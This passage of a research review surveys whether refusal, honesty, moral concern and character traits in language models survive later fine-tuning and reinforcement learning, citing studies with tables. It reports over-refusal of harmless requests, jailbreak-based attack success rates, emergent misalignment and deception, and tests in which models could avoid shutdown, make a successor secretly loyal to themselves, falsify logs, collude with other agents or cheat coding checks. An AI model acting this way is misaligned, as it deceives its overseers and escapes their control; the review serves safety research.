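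On two other sets of harmful requests, the chat model had more room to improve, so its score before the extra refusal training is a more useful floor. On StrongREJECT, the share of requests without a harmful answer rose from 44.8% to 90.5% with the larger amount of refusal training, then fell to 47.0% after training on 100 harmless examples, a retention of 0.05. On WildChat, which is measured with a safety score, retention was 0.23. Both figures are low, but retention can be as low for skills learned late in training. In the news-article experiments of Padmanabhan and colleagues, retention of such skills ranged from −0.13 to 0.85.

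The researchers also gave separate copies extra training in a skill, either science questions or recall of news articles, before training them on the same 100 harmless examples. This would have been close to a matched comparison if the skill training had worked better. In three of the four cases, the skill training raised the score by two points or less, and the final score was below the original. Only Qwen's recall of news improved much, rising from 32.1 to 39.4 before falling to 37.9. Its retention of 0.79 is well above the figures for refusal, but comes from only one case.

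In the Llama copy with the most refusal training, beginning the model's reply with a short apology cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harm and has lost only the connection between recognising it and refusing. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but any fluent model is likely to continue an apology with a refusal, even if it hasn't recognised harm.

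### Are a few bad examples to blame?

Some examples in a dataset that is harmless overall can cause most of the loss of refusal. During training, each example has a gradient, the direction and size of the weight change that would make its answer more likely. One theory, gradient conflict, is that certain harmless examples push the weights in a direction that undoes refusal.

If the theory were the whole explanation, leaving out those examples would keep refusal intact. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by two published methods and fine-tuned Llama on the 100 that conflicted least with refusal:

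| Llama 3.1 version | 100 random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 refusal examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 refusal examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Even with the least conflicting examples, the attack success rate was above 52% in every case. Conflict still matters, since choosing examples by the first method lowered the rate by 9 to 29 percentage points. The second method was less reliable, and in one case the examples it chose did more harm than randomly chosen ones.

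Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked at the size of each training example's gradient instead of its direction. A large gradient means the answer is very unlike what the model would have written. They trained three chat models with LoRA on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another. In some runs they used only the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients were closest in size to the median.

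Averaged over the stages, this selection cut attack success from 36.7% to 10.2% in Qwen2.5, from 44.2% to 18.3% in Llama 3.1 and from 16.6% to 6.0% in the smaller Qwen3. Part of the benefit came from training on less data, since training on a random fifth of the data lowered the rates to 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%. With the selected data, the models learned the new tasks about as well as under ordinary fine-tuning, or better. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected refusal further but lowered scores on the new tasks by one or two points.

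Scores on four tests of skills outside the training data, covering science, reading and common sense, hardly changed with the choice of training examples. No average differed by more than 1.6 points from the result of ordinary fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues do not list scores from before the training, so retention cannot be calculated, but the choice of examples clearly affected refusal much more than it affected these skills.

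In ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3's score in mathematics, which it had just been trained on, fell by 32.5 points after medical training. Selection reduced that loss to 2.5 points. Yet Qwen3 had the lowest attack success rate of the three models. Llama had the highest, although later training did not lower its average performance on earlier tasks. A model's loss of refusal was therefore a poor predictor of its loss of recently trained skills.

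### Treating the loss as forgetting

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) used methods from continual learning to preserve a model's refusal of harmful requests. They first trained Llama 2 on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on mathematics, judging whether film reviews were positive, or writing code.

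Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to 66.0% after mathematics and 46.4% after code, but only to 6.2% after film reviews. The four remedies below work in different ways:

- Dark Experience Replay (DER) keeps some safety examples and a record of how the safe model responded to them, and trains the model to go on responding in the same way.
- A-GEM also keeps safety examples, but uses them only to adjust any update that would make the model worse at them.
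- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety examples. It holds the model's internal state on the new task close to that of the safe model.
- Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) estimates which weights mattered most for safety and penalizes changes to them.

DER, for example, minimizes

$$\text{error on the new task} + \lambda \,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

where *x* is a stored harmful request, *z* is the set of scores that the safe model gave to possible next tokens, and *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the current model's set. The number λ controls how strongly the old behaviour counts against the new task.

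| Method | Maths: attack success / score (%) | Reviews: attack success / score (%) | Code: attack success / score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

DER preserved nearly all of the refusal behavior but lowered scores on the new task by one to three points. A-GEM did not lower scores on two of the three new tasks. EWC failed to protect refusal during mathematics training and lost more than half of the new coding skill. When the training data included some harmful examples, attack success rates were 77% to 87% with ordinary fine-tuning and below 6% with DER. LwF also kept attack success low when the share of harmful examples was small, but failed once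 that share grew.

DER's success is only limited evidence that refusal had been forgotten, because its constant practice may be teaching the model to refuse again. LwF is more informative because it preserved most of the model's refusal during fine-tuning on harmless data, without using any safety examples. This suggests that learning mathematics does not in itself require a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

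Every skill score in the table comes from the task being trained. A gain in mathematics during mathematics training is new learning and does not show that the model kept its older skills, which Alssum and colleagues did not test. The same limit applies to two methods that restrict how the weights can change. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial loss of refusal in two models after ordinary mathematics training, though less than after harmful training. Its method prevented most of that loss while keeping mathematics scores competitive. *AsFT* (2025) reduced harmful answers without lowering accuracy on the new task.

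The small effect of the film reviews is puzzling given Bach and colleagues' results. They found that the examples with the largest gradients, which did the most damage, tended to have very short answers, as in classification. Judging film reviews is a classification task, yet it harmed refusal least. One possible reason is that a model trained to give one-word verdicts answers harmful requests too briefly for a judge to count the replies as harmful. If so, the model appears safer partly because its answers are shorter.

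### Adding safety examples

The simplest remedy is to mix some refusals into the new training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples cut the share of most-harmful replies from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%), and the rate stayed above the model's original 5.5%.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, had more success with Llama 2. They added safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples and measured the attack success rate on SALAD-Bench, a large collection of harmful requests. The rate was about 58% without safety examples. It fell to 50.7% with 50 randomly chosen safety examples, 14.4% with 250 and 7.1% with 1,000.

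The choice of examples mattered most when there were few of them. Pham and colleagues compared four kinds: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary help. Refusals of harmful requests worked best. Spreading them evenly across types of harm helped further, with a result of 20.4% for 150 examples, compared with 27.4% for a random choice. Their main experiments seem to have used the base version of Llama 2, which rarely refused to begin with, so the examples may have taught refusal more than preserved it. Careful selection also beat random choice in chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but by smaller margins.

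More safety examples also bring more over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. As Pham and colleagues added safety examples, harmful answers fell more and more slowly, and refusals of harmless requests like this one became more common. In the runs of Alssum and colleagues with partly harmful data, DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked harmful, LwF refused 1% to 3%, and ordinary fine-tuning about 1%. Without the safe model's own rate, it is hard to tell how much of DER's over-refusal was already there before fine-tuning.

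### What attack success rate misses

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but so does one that can no longer write a coherent answer. Qi and colleagues found that training for more passes through Alpaca did not necessarily make replies more harmful, probably because overtrained models had become worse at answering harmful requests. The same may be true of the Llama model whose MMLU score had fallen almost to chance. Its attack success rate was four points lower after 5,000 examples than after 100, but that is weak evidence that its refusal had recovered.

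For this reason, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for measuring safety and skill together. It also found that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can depend on the set of harmful requests and the judge. For example, Guo and colleagues' chat models complied with 6% or 7% of the requests in one set but 55% of those in StrongREJECT.

Some testers count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as apologies. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this method undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, because training changes how the models word them. A model that still refuses, but in different words, would appear to have lost the value. Using a language model as the judge can avoid this mistake, though the scores may still be unstable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts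 Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large variation in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A difference of a few points between two studies, or between two methods tested once each, may therefore mean very little.

### Fine-tuned models in public use

Whereas laboratory experiments use fixed settings and a few favourite datasets, *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published for purposes ranging from coding to cybersecurity. The makers of a few of these models had weakened refusal on purpose. Han and Takahashi scored the models on harmful requests, over-refusal and general skill (MMLU and a set of hard reasoning tasks), with higher scores better on every measure.

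General skill suffered more than refusal did. Four models derived from the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 scored on average 9.2 points below the original on general skill and 0.7 points above it on harmful requests. But they also refused harmless requests much more often, which lowered their score on those requests by 20.1 points. The safest of the four gained 18.5 points on harmful requests and lost 29.7 on harmless ones, so much of its improvement may have come from refusing requests indiscriminately.

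For the Llama 3.2 group, with 1 billion weights, Han and Takahashi also tested the base model, so we can calculate how much of the chat model's advantage over it survived fine-tuning. The base model scored 17.5 points below the chat model on harmful requests and 13.5 points below on general skill. The seven fine-tuned models lost an average of 3.1 points on harmful requests and 9.0 points on general skill. They kept 82% of the chat model's advantage in refusal and 34% of its advantage in general skill.

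This is the reverse of what Guo and colleagues found after 100 examples, partly because the base-model floor leaves out skill from pretraining. Results on harmful requests also varied widely across the seven models, from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. The model with the largest loss scored close to the base model on general skill too, so its makers may have started from the base model, in which case it had no refusal to lose. Without that model, the average losses are 1.3 points on harmful requests and 8.4 on general skill.

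## Fine-tuning experiments on honesty, character and moral concern

Refusal may be a special case, because training on examples in which the model always helps discourages it from refusing. Those examples have no obvious bearing on honesty or on how a model weighs the interests of animals. If those values fade too, values seem to be fragile in general, but if they persist, refusal probably fades because of the content of the examples.

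### Opinions on contested questions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the positions that models take on subjects such as immigration, abortion and climate change. They chose 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, that call for a judgement and not just a fact. A model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely it was that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Averaging these estimates over a topic gives three shares that add up to 1. The drift in a stance *s* is the change in its share:

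$$\text{drift}_s = \text{share}_s(\text{after}) - \text{share}_s(\text{before})$$

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on one of two datasets, neither of which is meant to teach opinions. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, made the models more neutral. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, the other dataset, left that share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 0.15.

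Preference training came next, using DPO, SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO) or PPO (a form of RL). Bhatia and colleagues describe the further drift as minimal, but their figures only partly support this. In the Llama model trained on WildChat, no stance's share on abortion moved by more than 0.13. On climate change, however, the supportive share rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, a substantial fraction of the shift that supervised fine-tuning had caused on immigration.

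The researchers suspected that preference training changed little because the better and worse answers in standard datasets tend to differ in style rather than opinion. To test this, they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were marked as preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's share of supportive answers on immigration by 0.53, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO did not change it, probably because PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. Weakening the penalty allowed more drift.

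A stance learned in supervised fine-tuning therefore mostly survived later training that didn't favour another stance. When later training did favour another stance, some methods changed the model's stance. A skill would probably behave in much the same way. A harder test, which the main experiments don't include, would be to fine-tune a WildChat model on Alpaca and see whether it stayed neutral.

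### Concern for animals

*Helpfulness Hurts* instilled compassion for animals in a Llama 3.1 model by midtraining it on 3,000 synthetic documents about that value. The researchers then trained two copies of the model with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, and two with RL on 1,500 prompts. In each pair, one copy was trained on helpfulness data and the other on coding data.

The test, ANIMA, describes situations such as a farmer with too many wild horses on the land. A second model judges each reply on criteria such as whether it considers the animals' interests and offers less harmful options. The paper gives no score for Llama before midtraining, so there is no baseline for measuring how much of the effect was retained. An earlier study by the same group, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), provides a rough one. Its base model scored 10.2% on an older,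 26-question version of ANIMA, and 17% to 20% after ordinary instruction training with no special animal content. The table uses both ends of that range.

| Training after midtraining | ANIMA score, English (%) | Retention, floor 10.2% | Retention, floor 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Helpfulness, supervised | 35.7 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Coding, supervised | 65.2 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
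| Helpfulness, RL | 15.4 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Coding, RL | 30.3 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

These retention figures are approximate because the two versions of the test have different questions, but the order of the four arms doesn't depend on the floor. Supervised training on code kept the whole value, and the small rise is within the noise. RL on code removed more than half of it, so training on code does not always preserve the value. The two RL arms used different models to score the answers, so the difference between them is harder to interpret than the difference between the supervised arms.

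The pattern also appeared on questions in other languages, although all the supervised data was in English. On these questions, the midtrained model scored 38.6%, the helpfulness copy 22.9% and the coding copy 48.6%.

*Helpfulness Hurts* suggests that helpfulness training overwrites moral concern because the two share internal representations, but the researchers did not look inside the model. Some of the loss may instead come from shorter answers. When asked about the wild horses, the helpfulness copy gave a few lines on culling, fencing, permits and cost. The coding copy also put culling first, but went on to discuss fertility control and relocation and mentioned the ethical difficulties. Replies score higher on ANIMA when they raise such points, so a model that has only learned to be brief will score lower. Thede and colleagues found that fine-tuning can shorten answers by more than a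 third.

The helpfulness copy may also have become less capable overall. Some ANIMA questions test whether a model avoids extending moral concern to things that plainly cannot suffer. The midtrained model scored 56% on these, the coding copy 78% and the helpfulness copy 22%.

The only kind of reasoning the researchers tested was moral reasoning, using a set of 201 scenarios called MORU. On the 67 English scenarios, the midtrained model scored 58.0%, the helpfulness copy 46.4% and the coding copy 71.9%. The 25.5-point gap between the two copies is hard to trust, because when the same 67 scenarios were run as part of a three-language test, the coding copy led by only 2.8 points, which was not a significant difference. Across all three languages, the copies scored about the same (52.3% for helpfulness and 51.2% for coding).

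MORU is also a poor measure of skill because answers earn credit for things like minimizing harm. The researchers did not test mathematics, programming or factual knowledge. Their suggestion that midtrained values are more durable than gains in reasoning is therefore based on comparing one moral test with another.

The earlier study's results are less encouraging for midtraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh took the chat version of the same Llama model and trained one copy on documents about animal welfare and another on questions and answers about it. Then they trained both copies on instructions unrelated to animals.

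| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents (%) | Trained on questions and answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The advantage of the documents had disappeared after 5,000 examples. In a related experiment, a model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%, so probably little of the original gain was left. But scores in the second column rose by eleven points during training that had nothing to do with animals, so ANIMA evidently measures more than concern for animals, likely including skill at answering questions.

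### Character traits and the training objective

A training objective is the quantity that training tries to improve. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives on the same tasks, using LoRA throughout. They trained models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, with budgets that ran from 25,000 tokens to 800,000. Three of the objectives matter most here:

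- Ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes the example answers more likely.
- ORPO does the same but also pushes the model away from a worse answer to each question.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for some bad behaviour to half of the training prompts. The hope is that the model will then connect the behaviour with the request and not show it at other times.

The researchers measured refusal by wrapping harmful requests in five known jailbreaks. The choice of training objective made little difference up to 50,000 tokens. Attack success rates began to differ between objectives at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, rising fastest under supervised fine-tuning and DPO when the task was mathematics. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, a Llama model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems. With inoculation prompting, the attack success rate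 was only slightly higher, at 9.3%, and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

The choice of objective seems to matter less when results are averaged over all budgets. In mathematics, ORPO had the lowest average attack success rate (6.8%), followed by supervised fine-tuning (8.5%). The highest rate (11.5%) was for a method recommended in the paper for stability, which penalizes the model for diverging from the original model. In the other three subjects, all six objectives averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two percentage points. ORPO and DPO also had unsafe answers among their rejected examples, so they differed from the other methods in their data as well as their objective.

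To assess character, Vennemeyer and colleagues tested models for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, together known as the Dark Triad, by measuring how often they gave the answer typical of each trait. The scores stayed close to their original level until 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training and then rose, most under supervised fine-tuning, even though the training data was correct mathematics. ORPO and the penalty method prevented the rise, but inoculation prompting did not, although it had protected refusal. Scores for truthfulness, toxic language and gender bias stayed broadly stable under most objectives.

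These values did not decay together, and a method that protected one could leave another unprotected. The experiment included only the skills the models were learning, so the results can't show whether older skills fared better or worse than character did.

### Traits in models trained on their own outputs

A trait might also grow, especially if a model learns from text it wrote itself. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect). They gave models one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), misanthropy, general misalignment, or pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Each model then produced training data for the next, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength out of 100. In most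 of the supervised runs, the trait held steady or faded.

The results depended heavily on the amount of data. With enough examples, bliss lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing, but with very few, the outcome was nearly random. Superstitious optimism grew in a model that started from 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same starting model, changing only the random numbers used in later cycles, the trait never grew. When the experiment used free-form documents instead of conversations, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs.

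This is weaker evidence of persistence than it may seem, because every cycle in the supervised and document runs started again from the original model, and only the text passed from one generation to the next. The runs therefore show how well a trait survives copying, but not how well it survives further training of a model that already has it.

In one set of runs, the researchers kept training the same weights through repeated cycles of DPO, with the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. Traits grew under many settings and became extreme in some runs. Restarting each cycle from the original model almost always prevented this. The growth is not very surprising, because the procedure rewards a model for differing from the original, and the trait was the main difference. If a company keeps updating a chatbot on the answers its users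 like best, flattery could grow in a similar way.

Roe and colleagues checked whether the models still wrote coherently but did not test skills such as mathematics. When a trait grew strongly, the writing usually got somewhat worse. One very superstitious model ended up replying almost entirely in emoji.

### Honesty after unrelated training

Few studies measure honesty before and after training on unrelated data, and they use the word differently. One meaning is admitting ignorance, which *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides into recognizing the limits of one's knowledge (a capability) and saying so (a value in the sense used here).

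Researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on a set of factual questions. Afterwards it was much more likely to make up answers to unanswerable questions. Datasets of this kind pair every question with an answer, so the fine-tuning data contained thousands of examples of answering and none of declining to answer.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the model could still tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones by training probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the probes separated the two kinds of question well, and probes fitted to the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment. Honesty recovered substantially after only 60 updates on examples of saying "I don't know". The researchers conclude that fine-tuning damaged the expression of self-knowledge but not the self-knowledge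 itself.

Neither result is decisive. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Unanswerable questions may also have recognizable wording, which the probe could be detecting instead. The quick recovery may be new learning, like that of the chat model retrained on ten refusals.

The researchers' repair is better evidence. They looked for neurons that mattered for honesty but not for the new task, and restored those neurons' original weights. This alone raised the average score on five honesty tests from about 52 to 66, while resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it only to 54. Adding a small correction to the targeted reset raised the score to 73, and accuracy on the new task fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%, so the model had not needed to lose its honesty to learn the task.

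Mixing some "I don't know" examples into the fine-tuning data worked much less well. On one test, the model declined unanswerable questions only 2.3 percentage points more often than answerable ones. It had learned to say "I don't know" more or less indiscriminately, much as a model trained on too many safety examples refuses harmless requests.

Honesty in the other sense means not contradicting what one believes. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the MASK benchmark and with DeceptionBench, which compares a model's belief, its written reasoning and its final answer. The study was mainly about harmful data, but its controls used harmless data. The same Llama chat model was deceptive in 26.9% of cases before any fine-tuning, and in 24.7%, 24.0% and 22.2% after training on correct code, mathematics and medical advice respectively. These percentages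 are consistent with a test of about 180 cases, so the falls would amount to between four and nine answers and may be noise. The results give no sign that harmless training made the model more deceptive.

Even harmless training data can carry values. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied Chinese Qwen models that give false or evasive answers on politically sensitive subjects. The researchers used the Alpaca dataset as a control, expecting it to be neutral, but training on it produced high honesty scores. When DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rewrote the dataset's answers, training on them left the scores close to where they had started. The researchers think the original answers, which came from a Western model, may have carried Western values. If so, the training taught the model a different way of answering rather than uncovering an honest model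 beneath the censorship.

The evidence on honesty is thin and covers only a few mid-sized open models. Training on question-answering data made models less willing to admit ignorance, while training on ordinary data little changed their lying under pressure, so the two kinds of honesty seem to behave differently. Neither study reports how well the models kept their older skills through the harmless training, so we can't yet tell from these results whether honesty fades faster than skill.

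### Emergent misalignment

The experiments described so far mostly used harmless data for the later training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and later work also found it after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, bad financial advice and wrong mathematics.

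Hu and colleagues asked whether it extends to honesty. They trained the Llama chat model on three versions of each dataset, one correct, one with subtle faults and one with severe faults, and measured the share of cases in which it deceived:

| Training data | Correct (%) | Subtly wrong (%) | Severely wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| Mathematics | 24.0 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
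| Medical advice | 22.2 | 29.4 | 34.5 |

Training on wrong answers made the model more deceptive in every row, but the increases were irregular and the smallest are well within the noise. The MASK results were mostly clearer. On questions where the prompt supplied the facts, the honesty score was 55.1 after training on correct medical data and 38.0 after training on faulty medical data. The one exception was a set of prompts about disinformation, where training on faulty mathematics raised the score.

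A small share of bad data can make a model less honest. When the researchers mixed faulty medical advice into the Alpaca dataset, a 1% share lowered the honesty of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by a quarter on the MASK questions that supply facts, but lowered Llama's by only 8%. They also simulated an AI therapist that learned from its own best-rated conversations. Its deception rate was 27.9% with well-meaning users, close to the original model's 26.9%, but rose to 36.5% when every user wanted approval for something unwise.

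Skills stayed about the same in all the medical mixtures. The table compares models trained on Alpaca alone with models whose data also included faulty medical advice, with one faulty example for every five ordinary ones.

| Test | Llama, Alpaca only | Llama, with bad advice | Qwen, Alpaca only | Qwen, with bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.8 | 69.5 | 64.5 | 67.5 |
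| School mathematics | 77.4 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Coding | 62.8 | 64.6 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 22.2 | 22.2 | 31.3 | 28.8 |

The model gained a new disposition, which is different from an old one decaying towards its floor, although the result resembles the case people worry about, in which values are lost and skills remain. Training of the same kind on correct versions of the same datasets, covering the same subjects, did not make the model more deceptive, so the bad answers caused the change.

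How to prevent harmful changes depends on whether further training makes old dispositions decay or teaches new ones. Gentler training, or a penalty for moving away from the original model, might slow decay whatever the data, whereas the obvious remedy for a newly taught disposition is to find and remove the bad examples. To separate new dispositions from lost ability, the benchmark *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, also measures capability, coherence and refusal, and includes a harmless control for each harmful dataset.

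Even so, the results show one difference between values and skills. The mixtures contained wrong medical answers, which could in principle have taught a model to be wrong about everything. Mathematics and coding did not suffer, but the Qwen model became less honest on both tests, in situations unrelated to medicine. A likely reason is that the model already knew the right medical answers, so the examples taught it less about medicine than about whether to give correct answers.

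## Developers' tests of whether values survive reinforcement learning

In the medical-advice experiments, the content of the example answers determined whether a model became less honest. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts instead of giving it example answers. A score for solving equations or passing software tests does not measure honesty or concern for others. A score can also reward good behaviour, or accidentally reward cheating if the task has a loophole.

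Developers use reinforcement learning on a growing range of tasks, so they need to know whether the values they teach early still affect the finished model. In 2026 Anthropic reported that such values lasted, while OpenAI reported that they made little consistent difference outside tests that closely resembled the training material. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the later training rewarded different things in each case.

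### Values learned from documents

Both companies taught values through documents rather than conversations. The idea is that pretraining text includes many stories of machines that turn on people, so a language model may learn to predict that an AI will behave that way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only what the text said about AI. The control model was trained on ordinary text. Another model was also trained on synthetic articles, stories and research papers, about 1% of its data, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved well. A further model was trained on similar documents in which the AI behaved badly.

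The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The bad option always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the training also affected the model's choices in situations the documents didn't cover.

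On the covered questions, the control model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. On the held-back questions, the rates were 40% and 6%. Removing most of the text about AI, without adding any documents, lowered the rate on covered questions only to 31%.

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all the models the same way, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. Both stages included safety examples, but there was no RL. The researchers also trained versions that received the documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action on the covered questions.

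| Documents about well-behaved AI | Before post-training (%) | After post-training (%) | Share of advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 44.7 | 41.0 | – |
| Throughout training | 9.2 | 12.4 | 0.81 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 20.2 | 0.54 |
| Short final stage only | 0.9 | 14.4 | 0.61 |

The last column is a form of retention, calculated from the published rates. Its floor is the control model's rate at the same point in training, because post-training changed the control's behaviour too. The table uses results for models told in the prompt that they were AI assistants. Without that instruction, the three shares fall to 0.61, 0.28 and 0.45.

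With either prompt, the value lasted best in the model trained on the documents throughout, although training on them late had a larger immediate effect. Skills learned late were similarly fragile in Padmanabhan and colleagues' news-article experiments. However, the model trained on the documents throughout was also trained on about ten times as many of them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of earlier training from that of more training.

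Post-training removed more of the effect of documents about badly behaved AI than of documents about well-behaved AI. Midtraining on the first kind put a model 22.5 points above the control before post-training and 5.8 points above it afterwards, so 26% of the effect remained. With the same quantity of the second kind, 54% remained. Post-training included safety examples, which would tend to reinforce good behaviour and counteract bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues caution that these examples were mostly about refusing misuse, whereas the documents were about deception and the pursuit of power. They attribute the slight worsening of the well-behaved models to this mismatch.

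The model that read about badly behaved AI throughout training ended up choosing the bad action 26.8% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the control. The researchers had expected it to choose the bad action more often than the control. They suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

### Later training that rewards only skill

After post-training, Tice and colleagues trained the models further on data that had nothing to do with values: 1.9 million conversations (728 million tokens) of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rate of bad choices generally stayed where post-training had left it. Some earlier work had predicted elasticity, a return towards the behaviour learned in pretraining, but they found no sign of it.

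This is good evidence against the idea that any sustained training weakens values. The run was about 900 times as long as the longest in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments, where training on correct mathematics weakened refusal. But the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so they had little to learn from that part of the data. The training was also supervised, and RL might have a different effect.

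To test whether values survive RL, OpenAI researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues had published, about 340 million tokens, and the second on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the effects of the documents. The three models ended with similar scores in science and competitive programming.

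On the multiple-choice questions that came with the documents, the model trained on documents about good behaviour finished with the highest score and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour with the lowest, as expected. The gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on the held-back questions. During RL, the scores of the good-behaviour model and the control stayed level or fell slightly, while the bad-behaviour model's score rose and then fell.

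The next seven tests used open-ended chat. They measured, for example, how well the models followed OpenAI's published rules, whether they deceived users when continuing real ChatGPT conversations, and whether they would remove safety checks to make a system more efficient. On five of the seven, the documents about good and bad behaviour led to similar scores. On another, a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the model trained on the documents about bad behaviour did better. Both midtrained models scored at least as high as the control on every test.

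If documents about treacherous machines improve behaviour as much as documents about trustworthy ones, the models can't have been learning to copy the behaviour described. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make AI alignment more prominent for the model. That would also fit the odd result in the smaller models, where training on documents about bad behaviour from the start led to better behaviour in the end.

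The company also tested the models as agents, which use tools and take several steps towards a goal. In some of these tests, the model had a chance to break rules secretly. Others used coding problems that had no honest solution, so a model could pass the automatic checks only by cheating. The model that had read about good behaviour was the best of the three at not falsifying logs and not colluding with other AI agents, but the worst at honestly checking a long document. Averaged over all the tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

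The chat and agent results are mainly about generalization. If the documents never changed how the model behaves as an agent, there was no change for RL to remove. The multiple-choice results are more relevant to persistence, because the documents did change the models' answers, and part of that change remained after RL that didn't reward it.

Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during RL. This is evidence against the idea that values simply wear away while a model practises mathematics and code. It is weaker evidence about finished chatbots, because these models had never been through safety training, so RL had less to wear away. Some of the tests also depend partly on skill. One counts made-up facts and insecure code as failures, and a model that reasons better will probably produce less of both.

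### Later training that rewards good behaviour

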